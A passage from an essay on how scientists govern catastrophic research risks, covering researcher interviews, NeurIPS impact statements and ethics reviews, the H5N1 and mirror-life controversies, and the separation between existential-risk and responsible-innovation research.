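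Asilomar has since become shorthand for scientific self-restraint. AI researchers met there in 2017 and produced 23 principles, and biologists met there again in 2025. Sundaram thinks admiration for it has made people overlook less dramatic methods, such as employees organising within technology companies and a conference that required researchers to write about the consequences of their work.

### What researchers say about governing themselves

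Sundaram's approach depends on scientists being willing to take part. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (2022), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 15 researchers and technologists in universities, companies and civil-society organisations. About half worked on AI and half on biotechnology. Four-fifths were in the United States and the rest in the European Union. Two-thirds were men, and more than a third were at the top of their field.

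To find interviewees, Nathan and Hyams began with their own and their colleagues' contacts and asked them to suggest others. They then looked for people who would fill gaps in seniority, research area, location, gender and policy experience. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes. They grouped recurring ideas from the interviews, revised the groups as they reread the transcripts, and arrived at four themes.

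Nathan and Hyams call the first theme the "engineering mindset", a strong curiosity about how things work that leaves little room for interest in policy. One senior AI researcher said he would rather not think about governance because he found it boring and distressing. An experiment gives a scientist quick feedback, while years of work on policy may produce none, so Nathan and Hyams do not attribute this lack of interest to bad character.

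Many interviewees said that they cared about governance but their colleagues didn't. They had detailed opinions on publication rules, pauses in research and screening DNA orders, but these opinions were often about a neighbouring field. One researcher who had watched the rules for DNA synthesis develop was amazed that protein designers had nothing similar. A computer scientist said that people building advanced AI knew somebody would have to create laws to control it, but thought that was "somebody else's job".

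Nathan and Hyams describe a pattern they call "Collingridge misalignment". When a technology is new and easy to change, the scientists who could steer it tend to disregard their influence, while the people interested in its dangers work in adjacent fields and have no direct control. This adds to the Collingridge dilemma, because a danger may go unaddressed even if someone notices it early.

On the second theme, self-government, interviewees generally thought that experts had to be involved because nobody else understood the technology, though one compared this to putting foxes in charge of the chicken coop. A biologist complained that "we can't get anyone else to govern us" and said the problem was not a desire to self-govern. Several praised the voluntary consortium of DNA suppliers but noted that it covered only about 80 per cent of orders. They doubted that anything like Asilomar would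 happen today. One thought that because recombinant DNA turned out to be quite safe, biologists had concluded from Asilomar that there had never been anything to worry about.

The third theme was incentives, which interviewees treated as the main cause of scientists' behavior. They said high salaries drew good problem-solvers into technical work and away from policy. Most were less critical of universities than of companies, because academics who break the rules can lose their funding. When one AI researcher had to suggest a reform, he hesitated and then proposed regulating big technology companies.

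The fourth theme was norms and persuasion. Some interviewees expected attitudes to change after a disaster. Others said academic fashion leads funders to prefer exciting new materials to the dull work of predicting what a DNA sequence does. A few said effective altruism had helped people keep working on governance. Nathan and Hyams suggest studying what makes the movement effective at this, and writing catastrophic risk into funding bodies' rules.

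### The missing public, and the limits of 15 interviews

Interviewees rarely thought of the people a technology might harm as participants in governing it, and they understood self-government as government by scientists. The exception was a scientist at the European Commission. When the interviewer suggested involving everyone affected, one AI researcher was in favour but said, "I struggle to think about how that could happen".

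Nathan and Hyams also conclude that responsible-innovation frameworks do not cover global catastrophic risk, which institutions treat as a security matter if they address it at all. They add that the frameworks may even be in tension with governing such risks, and cite as further evidence that their interviewees did not mention responsible innovation when discussing how to change research culture. This last point is weak evidence, because "responsible research and innovation" is mainly a European policy term and most of the interviewees worked in the United States. A better reason to accept the conclusion is that the frameworks do not rank harms by severity, even though their emphasis on anticipation leaves room for considering catastrophes.

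The sample also limits conclusions about scientists in general. Nathan and Hyams did not aim for a representative group, and people who agree to a long interview on global catastrophe are probably more interested in it than most. That could explain why so many described themselves as exceptions. Scientists may also care more about policy than they admit to one another, so that each wrongly believes he or she is unusual. The interviews do not show which explanation is right. The second would be better news, because Sundaram's joint pledges might then work quickly.

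The interviews also predate the 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI scientists and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so claims that hardly anyone in AI research takes the subject seriously are now out of date. The gap between interest and control may have lasted longer, since signing a statement doesn't commit researchers to changing their own projects.

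### A responsibility requirement in practice

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, provides a large test of what happens when scientists have to consider the consequences of their work. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering "both positive and negative outcomes". The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply to them.

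Existential-risk researchers took an early interest in the broader impact requirement. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) assessed it by comparing it with similar schemes, such as ethics committees and funders' impact requirements. Five of the paper's six authors worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) then collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10 per cent of papers had effectively opted out, with the share reaching a quarter among theory papers but only 1 per cent among papers on social aspects of machine learning. The average statement was 169 words long. The shortest was two words, "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337. Authors used words for benefits more often than words for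 harms. Two-thirds of the papers had an author based in North America and only three had one based in Africa, so the people predicting the effects on society were not representative of it.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is a close reading of 300 of the statements. Efficiency came up in 30 per cent, bias in 24 per cent and privacy in 19 per cent. Almost two-thirds mentioned who might be affected, but only 24 per cent suggested who should address the harms. Researchers seemed to have written most statements after finishing their research, partly because many projects were well advanced when the conference announced the rule. The paper also reports a separate survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on their statements.

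The requirement therefore led authors to anticipate some effects, but too late to change the project, and they did not have to consult anyone outside the project. Of the four dimensions, it left out inclusion and made responsiveness very unlikely.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. One item asked whether authors had discussed their work's possible negative effects on society. Authors could answer no, and the organisers told reviewers to reward honesty about harms rather than punish it.

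Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found what happened next.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What the conference asked for | A separate statement on benefits and harms | An answer on a checklist, with discussion of harms encouraged |
| Accepted papers with a substantive statement | About 90% | 32.9% |
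| Median length of a statement | 138 words | 113 words in the main text |

The two teams identified statements in different ways, but this can't explain such a large drop. Most authors had apparently written about consequences because they had to. The one-third who continued are still notable, since machine-learning papers before 2020 very rarely discussed effects on society.

Liu and colleagues also read 231 of the 2021 statements. Only 11 per cent proposed a way to reduce the harm, and 2 per cent reported implementing one. Many authors blamed possible harms on malicious users or poor data, which they saw as beyond their control. They repeated a short list of misuses, from fake news to biochemical weapons, that differ enormously in severity. An existential-risk researcher would want authors to say which misuses deserved the most attention.

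The conference had more success with ethics reviewers than with paragraphs about consequences, because it could make acceptance conditional on changes. In 2021 it recruited 105 ethics reviewers, many from outside machine learning, to comment on papers that ordinary reviewers had flagged. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers accepted eight papers on condition that their authors made changes, which they all did, and rejected one on ethical grounds.

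Flagging was unreliable, however. The organisers sent 882 papers to two separate committees. One flagged 23 and the other 22, with only three papers in common. If they had flagged papers at random, they would probably have had one or none in common, so they were not simply guessing, but whether a paper got an ethics review still depended heavily on who read it.

Jessica Hullman (2024) reports in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* that ICML, another major conference, later introduced its own compulsory impact statements. NeurIPS (2026) was still recruiting ethics reviewers this year and asking each to read up to five papers. But these checks come at the end of a project, when a reviewer who finds a serious danger can do little more than keep the paper out of one conference.

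### The dispute over bird flu

In 2011 scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. They wanted to understand how dangerous viruses begin to spread among humans. Newspapers called it a doomsday virus, and other scientists objected to the work. The American government's biosecurity advisers asked the journals to leave out some details. The advisers changed their minds in 2012 after seeing revised papers, and the journals published the work that year. The government paused funding for this kind of research in 2014 and later lifted the pause.

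The details were an information hazard, but they might also have helped scientists recognise a dangerous strain in the wild and prepare for it. Bostrom notes that defenders of openness argue it lets more people work on countermeasures. Whoever decided had to weigh a better chance of spotting a natural pandemic against a higher chance of a deliberate one, though nobody could measure either chance.

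Much of the argument concerned a different danger, that the virus might escape from the laboratory. Nathan and Hyams report that the scientists who ran the experiments accused their critics of exaggerating the chance of this. Withholding a paper does not prevent an escape, since the virus already exists. A decision before the experiment could have addressed both dangers.

By the time a paper reaches a journal, it is also late to keep the work secret. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees pointed out that several institutions may have worked on the project, and reviewers and conference audiences may have heard about it. Another described a problem like Szilard's: academics who hear a warning about a destructive technology will want to explore it, and their interest helps others work out how to build it.

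A third interviewee said that the publication of research on horsepox, a relative of smallpox, had made many synthetic biologists think about what they should publish. But he doubted that journals could solve the problem, because editors would disagree and journals that cared less would gain business. A single willing journal can publish a dangerous paper. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and a good reason for journals to decide jointly.

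### Who can judge a secret

The scientists who made a discovery understand it best, but they also have the most to gain from publishing it. A government can keep secrets and apply the same rule to every laboratory, but it may also hide its own mistakes. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published an article by Howard Morland about how the hydrogen bomb works, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Morland argued that letting a few experts declare subjects off limits protected the nuclear establishment from scrutiny. His concern was legitimate, but citizens can debate how many bombs their country should have without knowing how to build one.

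Public deliberation is therefore most practical on questions that people can discuss without knowing secret details. These include whether scientists should make viruses more transmissible at all, what benefit would justify it, and who lives near the laboratory. The SPICE workshops suggest that people can judge an experiment's safety separately from its purpose, although nothing about the balloon experiment was secret. If a funder asks these questions before paying for the work and decides to refuse, there will also be no results to keep secret.

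Some cases will still depend on details that only a few people should see. Bostrom's "structured transparency" could help with these. He proposed it to prevent the abuse of surveillance. Several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, and each official sees only the information he or she needs. A similar arrangement for research might use a panel of scientists, security specialists and people from outside both fields, appointed by different bodies. The panel would read the full paper in confidence and publish its criteria, the number of papers it had restricted and a date for reviewing each restriction. Authors could appeal. The NeurIPS ethics reviewers show that a scientific institution can recruit many outsiders, though those reviewers could not reject papers and did not have to keep dangerous secrets.

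A larger panel would represent more people but would also be more likely to leak. If each member had a 1 per cent chance of revealing something each year, the annual chance of at least one leak would be about 5 per cent with five members and 18 per cent with 20. The outsiders would also learn things they could not explain to the people they represented. The public would have to trust them, and would have more reason to do so if it had helped choose them and write the criteria they apply.

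## What cooperation there has been

Existential-risk researchers and responsible-innovation scholars have cooperated mostly in shallow ways. They have appeared together, as when the Future of Life Institute interviewed Maynard and Stilgoe in 2017, and have borrowed one another's ideas. They have seldom produced joint work, and it is hard to find an institution they run together. In each case it matters who set the question as well as who took part, because people who join later can improve the answer but have little chance to object to the question itself.

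### Two chapters in one report

In 2014 Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser, asked academics and others for evidence on how policymakers should handle innovation and risk. The result, the Government Office for Science's *Innovation* (2014), has twelve chapters. Stirling wrote the fourth, on democratic choice between paths of innovation. Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, both at Oxford, wrote the tenth, on existential risk from new technologies. The volume also includes shorter case studies, among them one on genetically modified crops in developing countries, by Phil Macnaghten and a colleague, and one on climate engineering, by Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Cambridge centre.

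Both groups were therefore well represented, but they barely engaged with each other. Stirling refers readers to several other chapters, such as the one on public dialogue, but not to the one on existential risk. Beckstead and Ord draw on responsible innovation in only one sentence, and use it in a way its founders might not have expected.

In February 2009, about 20 leading AI researchers met to discuss the social effects of their field for its main American association. One of their three groups considered whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. Its members were sceptical, and suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Beckstead and Ord object that the worried researchers and members of the public were not represented at the meeting, and that the panel did not explain its scepticism. They write that this went against the standard advice on inclusion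 in responsible innovation, citing the 2013 paper by Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten.

Beckstead and Ord contrast the panel's confidence with a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Only 29 replied, and the median respondent gave an 8 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Beckstead and Ord warn against taking that figure at face value, since AI researchers are experts in building systems, not in forecasting their effects on society. But they think it shows that the panel should not have treated the worry as science fiction.

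Here two existential-risk researchers argued that wider participation would have given extinction a fairer hearing, whereas critics of existential-risk research often assume it would shift attention from extinction to present harms. The researchers borrowed only part of the idea, though, since they wanted more people to discuss whether the danger was real but did not suggest asking those people whether anyone should build such machines.

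The volume also contains an agreement that nobody seems to have noticed. Stirling describes climate engineering as a technology that threatens "particularly acute and irreversible forms of 'lock in'". Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh make nearly the same point in their case study: if people began to spread reflective particles in the stratosphere and then stopped, the climate might warm suddenly and catastrophically. Stirling reached this point by studying how industries entrench themselves and the Cambridge researchers by studying catastrophes, and they could quite easily have written a joint chapter on lock-in.

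Beckstead and Ord would have found it harder to agree with Stirling on probability, because they rely on expected cost even for extremely small risks, while he thinks such calculations are unreliable for new technologies. Both chapters went to the same adviser, who could use either without settling the dispute. I would describe the cooperation as appearing together, with one borrowed idea. There is no sign that it changed how either group worked.

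Other borrowing has been similarly one-sided. Sandbrink and colleagues first presented differential technology development as a responsible-innovation principle, then made a more modest claim for it. The 2018 special issue of *Futures* came closer to joint work, but both researchers who introduced it worked at an existential-risk centre.

### The warning about mirror life

Scientists' campaign against "mirror life" is the most successful recent case of people from different fields working together on a possible catastrophe. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. Nobody has created one, but chemists do make individual mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

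On 12 December 2024 the journal *Science* published "Confronting risks of mirror life", according to the press release *Policy Forum* (2024). The paper argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. It had 38 authors, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article from kz24.news. They included Craig Venter, who helped to sequence the human genome, and the Nobel laureates Greg Winter and Jack Szostak, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. They also published a 299-page technical report setting out their evidence.

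Their main reason is that immune systems detect bacteria by the shape of their molecules, as do many of the viruses and other microbes that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might escape all of them. It could then cause severe infections in people, animals and plants, and multiply in soil or water.

A mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage, because it could digest fewer of the nutrients around it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that it might spread anyway because it would lack predators, and that somebody could engineer it to digest more. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) quotes one of the authors, the Yale immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, as saying that out-of-control mirror bacteria "could be devastating for the entire world".

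The authors did not want to stop all related research. Their starting points for discussion, listed in slides on the US National Academies website, were that work on synthetic cells and on mirror molecules for medicine should continue, and that scientists should study the risks openly without moving closer to making the organism. They also proposed that governments and scientists consider how to govern the technologies needed to make it.

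The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the authors had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis persuaded them of the danger. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been one of four lead scientists on a large American government grant for mirror-cell research. She abandoned the goal the year before the article appeared. Because these scientists were giving up their own ambitions, their warning is more credible than one from people with nothing to lose, and it is harder to suspect them of self-interest, as critics did with scientists after Asilomar in 1975.

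The range of fields involved also helped. Chemistry World lists synthetic biology, ecology, global health and policy among the authors' specialities, and The Straits Times adds immunology and biosecurity. A chemist who builds mirror proteins has no particular reason to know how a plant fights infection, but an immunologist and an ecologist can each say which natural defences would fail.

### Has the restraint held?

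Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion piece from 2026, describes the result as a moratorium that has held so far. That is generous, because scientists have stated a norm but no binding rule enforces it. According to The Biologist, the scientists who issued the warning do not believe that anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria. RAND, an American research organisation, is more concerned. A summary of its strategy, Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, notes that some laboratories have said they aim to build a working mirror cell, and that some scientists may go ahead despite the warnings.

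Researchers have also given up fairly little by holding back, because a mirror bacterium is still a distant prospect. In 2024 the authors thought it was at least a decade away, and BBC Science Focus gives experts' estimates of 10 to 30 years. The restraint won't be seriously tested until a laboratory could make one within a year or two.

The Mint columnist lists five conditions that made restraint possible:

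- The scientists in the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm.
- No commercial investors had put money into the dangerous capability.
- The community was small enough to coordinate.
- No government had staked its competitive position on getting there first.
- The pioneers were willing to abandon their own work.

The columnist thinks all five conditions were necessary, but a single success cannot prove that. The list does help explain why AI developers have not done the same. Companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and the American government wants to beat China. It would be unwise to treat mirror life as a model for AI without first asking how many of the five conditions apply.

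### Meetings and official positions

After the article appeared, its authors helped to set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to organise a wider discussion. The Fund and the Institut Pasteur held a conference in Paris in June 2025, with a public seminar streamed online. Yasmine Belkaid, the institute's president, also sits on the Fund's advisory committee, so the host was not independent of the Fund. Margaret Buckingham, who chairs the institute's ethics committee, said at the conference that "research to create mirror life should not be pursued".

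Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of ‘Mirror Life’* (2025) describes an annual conference on synthetic life in Manchester, where scientists, engineers and policymakers discussed the subject later in 2025. More than 125 people attended another meeting, which Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno, organised with money from the Fund and an American government health grant. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risks, reports that in 2026 the Fund supported discussions at a meeting of immunologists and at a forum of national ethics councils, and planned others with Africa's national science academies. The National University of Singapore held a conference on 28 September 2026.

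Official bodies have shown interest more often than they have taken positions. The US National Academies have hosted discussion, but the slides on their website present the 2024 authors' recommendations, not their own. UNESCO's bioethics committee drew up a concept note for a report on synthetic biology as a whole. Its headings include the precautionary principle, future generations, justice and solidarity, which cover most of what both communities care about. But the note was a draft for discussion, not a UNESCO position on mirror life. The European Commission's ethics advisers list the subject among the issues they are watching, under the Ethics Advice Mechanism's title *Advances and risks in mirror life research*.

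Two bodies connected with the United Nations have gone further, though neither can bind a government. United Nations University published a brief calling for international guardrails to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. According to kz24.news, the Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned in 2026 that self-replicating mirror cells could in some scenarios spread past natural barriers, with potentially catastrophic results.

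### Where people disagree

Some of the disagreement is about the size of the danger. Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so every prediction about one is an inference from ordinary biology. According to kz24.news, British government science advisers pointed out that a reversed structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells in some of the usual ways. That is a reason to doubt the most extreme claims, such as the certain end of all life on Earth, but not much of a reason to build a mirror organism to test them.

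People also disagree about where research should stop. The 2024 paper supported continued research on synthetic cells. At the end of 2025, however, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned that other kinds of bioscience might inadvertently make mirror life easier to create. If so, a rule against only the final step would leave most of the work leading to it unrestricted. But a rule against the earlier steps would restrict scientists who have no interest in mirror life and may be working on useful medicines.

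The sharpest difference is over method, and it closely resembles the divide between existential-risk research and responsible innovation. According to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), participants at the Arizona State and Nevada meeting discussed how governance, safety and public dialogue could develop alongside the science, rather than whether such work should ever happen. RAND's researchers think this kind of adaptive approach gives little protection here, because there would be few reliable early warnings and the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible.

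RAND has the better argument about the organism itself. Responsiveness, as the term is used in responsible innovation, depends on learning something in time to change course, and that might not be possible with a mirror bacterium. But adaptive governance is still sensible for the earlier steps. Regulators could tighten or loosen the rules on mirror molecules as they learn which ones bring the organism closer, while keeping a fixed rule against making it.

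### The part social scientists had

There is little evidence that social scientists contributed much to the warning. Descriptions of the authors' fields do not mention sociology or science and technology studies, although "policy" could include a few people who have worked in those areas. The connection to existential-risk research is easier to find. The authors included biosecurity experts, and the Fund reports its activities in a newsletter for organisations that work on global catastrophic biological risks.

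The Arizona State meeting is the most likely exception. The university has long been a centre for responsible innovation. Its nanotechnology centre practised real-time technology assessment for over ten years, and Maynard also worked at the university. But this history does not establish who attended the meeting, and biologists had already framed the problem before it took place.

As a result, biologists and biosecurity experts produced the work jointly, and others were then invited to discuss it. This probably did little harm on the central question of whether to make a mirror bacterium, because a sociologist would have been unlikely to change the answer. But biologists have no special authority on some other questions, such as which useful research to give up for a safety margin, who should inspect laboratories, and whether scientists in poorer countries should get a say in rules that will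 apply to them.

The European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. A responsible-innovation scholar could also have asked how three of the world's largest funders came to support a goal that leading scientists in the field now reject, and whether anyone at the time asked what it was for. That would have been the most useful contribution such a scholar could make, because the answer might help prevent the next mistake in a different field.

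### Asilomar again, and a British panel

In February 2025, fifty years after the first meeting there, biologists returned to Asilomar to discuss the future of their field. The programme included biological weapons, which the 1975 agenda had left out. Luis Campos, a historian of science, was among the organisers, so a historian helped plan the agenda instead of only being invited to comment on it. But a meeting of a few days is not a shared institution, and the presence of people from the humanities doesn't by itself show that existential-risk researchers and responsible-innovation scholars worked together.

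The British government also has an advisory panel on responsible innovation in engineering biology (designing living things for practical use). A standing panel could be the shared institution that the two communities lack. It would need members from both communities, a say in its own agenda, and ministers who replied publicly to its advice. The panel's title is not evidence that it meets these conditions, since a committee with "responsible innovation" in its name could consist entirely of synthetic biologists and company executives.

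### How far apart the fields are

Two recent studies have tried to measure the distance between the two fields with publication data. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues, including Sundaram and Kemp, searched a large open database for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They found 3,437 and grouped together those that cite the same works.

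The literature grew from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Jehn and colleagues identified ten clusters, including artificial intelligence, climate change, pandemics, governance and food security. None of the ten is about responsible innovation. They also found that most of the research comes from the United States and Britain, and that a small group of authors wrote many of the articles. Jehn and colleagues recommend new conferences, possibly new journals, and more links with neighbouring disciplines.

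The missing cluster suggests, but doesn't show, that nobody has made the connection. Nuclear war has no cluster either, although researchers have studied it for decades. The search would also miss any paper on the governance of dangerous research that used neither phrase, and responsible-innovation scholars often prefer other terms.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and a language model to select those on AI safety or AI ethics, which came to 6,442. Of these, 45 per cent matched only safety keywords, 46 per cent only ethics keywords, and under 10 per cent both.

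Among authors with at least two such papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group. If the two groups were the same size and people chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50 per cent. But about half of these authors had matched keywords from both lists at some point, so many researchers have at least touched on the other subject.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the network depends on a few people to connect it. Someone who has written one paper with a safety researcher and another with an ethics researcher links the two. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and counted how many chains ran through the best-connected authors. They then shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random and counted again.

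| Measure | Actual network | Labels shuffled at random |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Comparing the columns in the first two rows shows that most of the dependence on a few authors would exist even if the labels meant nothing, because some people in any field write far more papers than others. Roytburg and Miller treat this dependence as a sign that the exchange between safety and ethics is fragile, but I think it mostly shows that co-authorship networks in general are fragile. The last row is better evidence of a divide, since safety and ethics researchers are harder to connect than would be expected by chance.

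The study gives only indirect evidence about the relationship between existential-risk research and responsible innovation. Much AI safety research concerns ordinary reliability and has little to do with extinction, and an AI ethicist who measures bias may never ask who wanted the system built. Co-authorship data also miss other kinds of exchange, such as Beckstead and Ord's use of the 2013 responsible-innovation paper or the publication of two chapters in the same government volume.

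For that reason the study may overstate how little the ideas spread. But it could also understate how separate existential-risk research and responsible innovation are. AI safety and AI ethics researchers go to some of the same conferences, and many of them trained in computer science. A philosopher who studies extinction and a sociologist who studies laboratories usually have neither in common. That may be another reason why Nathan and Hyams's interviewees did not mention responsible innovation.

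### What could be done next

The easiest improvement would be to have contributors respond to one another. The next time the Government Office for Science collects evidence on technology and risk, it could ask contributors such as Stirling, Beckstead and Ord to write a joint page on where they agree, where they don't, and what evidence would change their minds. This would take each of them a few days. The likely obstacle is that officials prefer advice that supports a single course of action, and a published disagreement gives ministers more to explain.

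Research funders could add a question about catastrophic risk to their existing responsibility requirements, and UKRI and its research councils are well placed to try this. Funders should ask the question before awarding a grant, because in the case of mirror life, public money had supported the goal for years before anyone objected loudly. Applicants should not be the only ones to answer it. The scientists who wanted to build mirror cells were intelligent and well-meaning, but they did not see the danger until they had worked through it with people from other fields.

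Suppose a council receives 2,000 applications a year, and 1 per cent of them raise a serious concern. If two outside specialists each spend a day on each of those 20, the review takes 40 days of expert time. Answering the question would take more time. If every applicant spends an hour on it, they spend 2,000 hours in total, most of them wasted on projects that could not hurt anyone. A council could avoid much of this by asking only in fields such as synthetic biology and virology.

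The main obstacle is that people will treat the question as a formality, as they have with much of responsible innovation. Experience at NeurIPS also suggests that reviewers will disagree about which projects to flag. A council could have two people screen each application separately and look further if either is worried. This would produce more false alarms, but that is tolerable when a false alarm takes up two days and missing a real problem could do far more harm.

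Including the public in assessments of catastrophic risk is more ambitious, but the same 2014 volume contains a good British precedent. Lisa Jardine, who chaired Britain's fertility regulator, describes how it consulted people in 2012 about replacing unhealthy mitochondria in eggs and embryos, which newspapers called making "three-parent babies". The regulator held workshops in three cities, each with 30 people who met twice. It also surveyed nearly 1,000 people, held two open meetings and a small patient focus group, and received 1,836 responses to a questionnaire. Scientists reviewed the safety evidence separately.

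The regulator told ministers there was general support for the treatment, as long as it was safe enough and properly regulated. Jardine believes that evidence of real public participation swayed a later debate in Parliament. She was proud of the exercise and is hardly neutral, but the design is detailed enough for others to copy.

Organisers of a similar exercise on mirror life could ask people how much useful research they would give up for a wider safety margin, and who should enforce the limit. They should not ask people to vote on whether the bacteria would survive in soil. The Government Office for Science could run the exercise in Britain with Sciencewise, the public-dialogue programme that supported the fertility consultation. Secrecy would be less of a problem than it was with bird flu, because the scientists published their reasoning about mirror life years before anyone could act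 on it. Paying 90 people £150 for each of two meetings would cost £27,000. Staff time would cost much more, and the process might be slow. The fertility regulator spent over three years on its work with scientists, ethicists and the public.

Officials might also ignore the result. France has a partial remedy for large building projects. An independent commission runs a public debate for about four months, and the developer then has three months to announce whether the project will continue and what will change. The French contributors to the Government Office for Science volume think this has worked well for roads and railways but admit debates on new technologies have gone badly. The duty to reply is still worth copying, since it costs almost nothing and makes it harder to hold a consultation for show.

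The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund could act sooner than any government. It could invite two or three responsible-innovation scholars to help plan its next meetings, and commission a history of how funders came to support mirror-life research. Employing a historian and a sociologist for a year would cost little compared with a series of international conferences. Some biologists may fear that social scientists will reopen a question they regard as settled. The Fund could ease that fear by asking the scholars to help with open questions, such as which earlier steps toward mirror life should be allowed.

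Conference organisers and journal editors could make such work easier to publish. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. These would mainly take organisers' time. But a strict rule on co-authorship would encourage teams to add a name at the last minute. The American synthetic-cell programme ran the same risk when it required a bioethicist. It would be better to reserve space for papers whose authors can show that they chose the question together. Young researchers will still hesitate to write these papers if hiring committees in their own disciplines don't count them, a problem that conferences can't fix alone.
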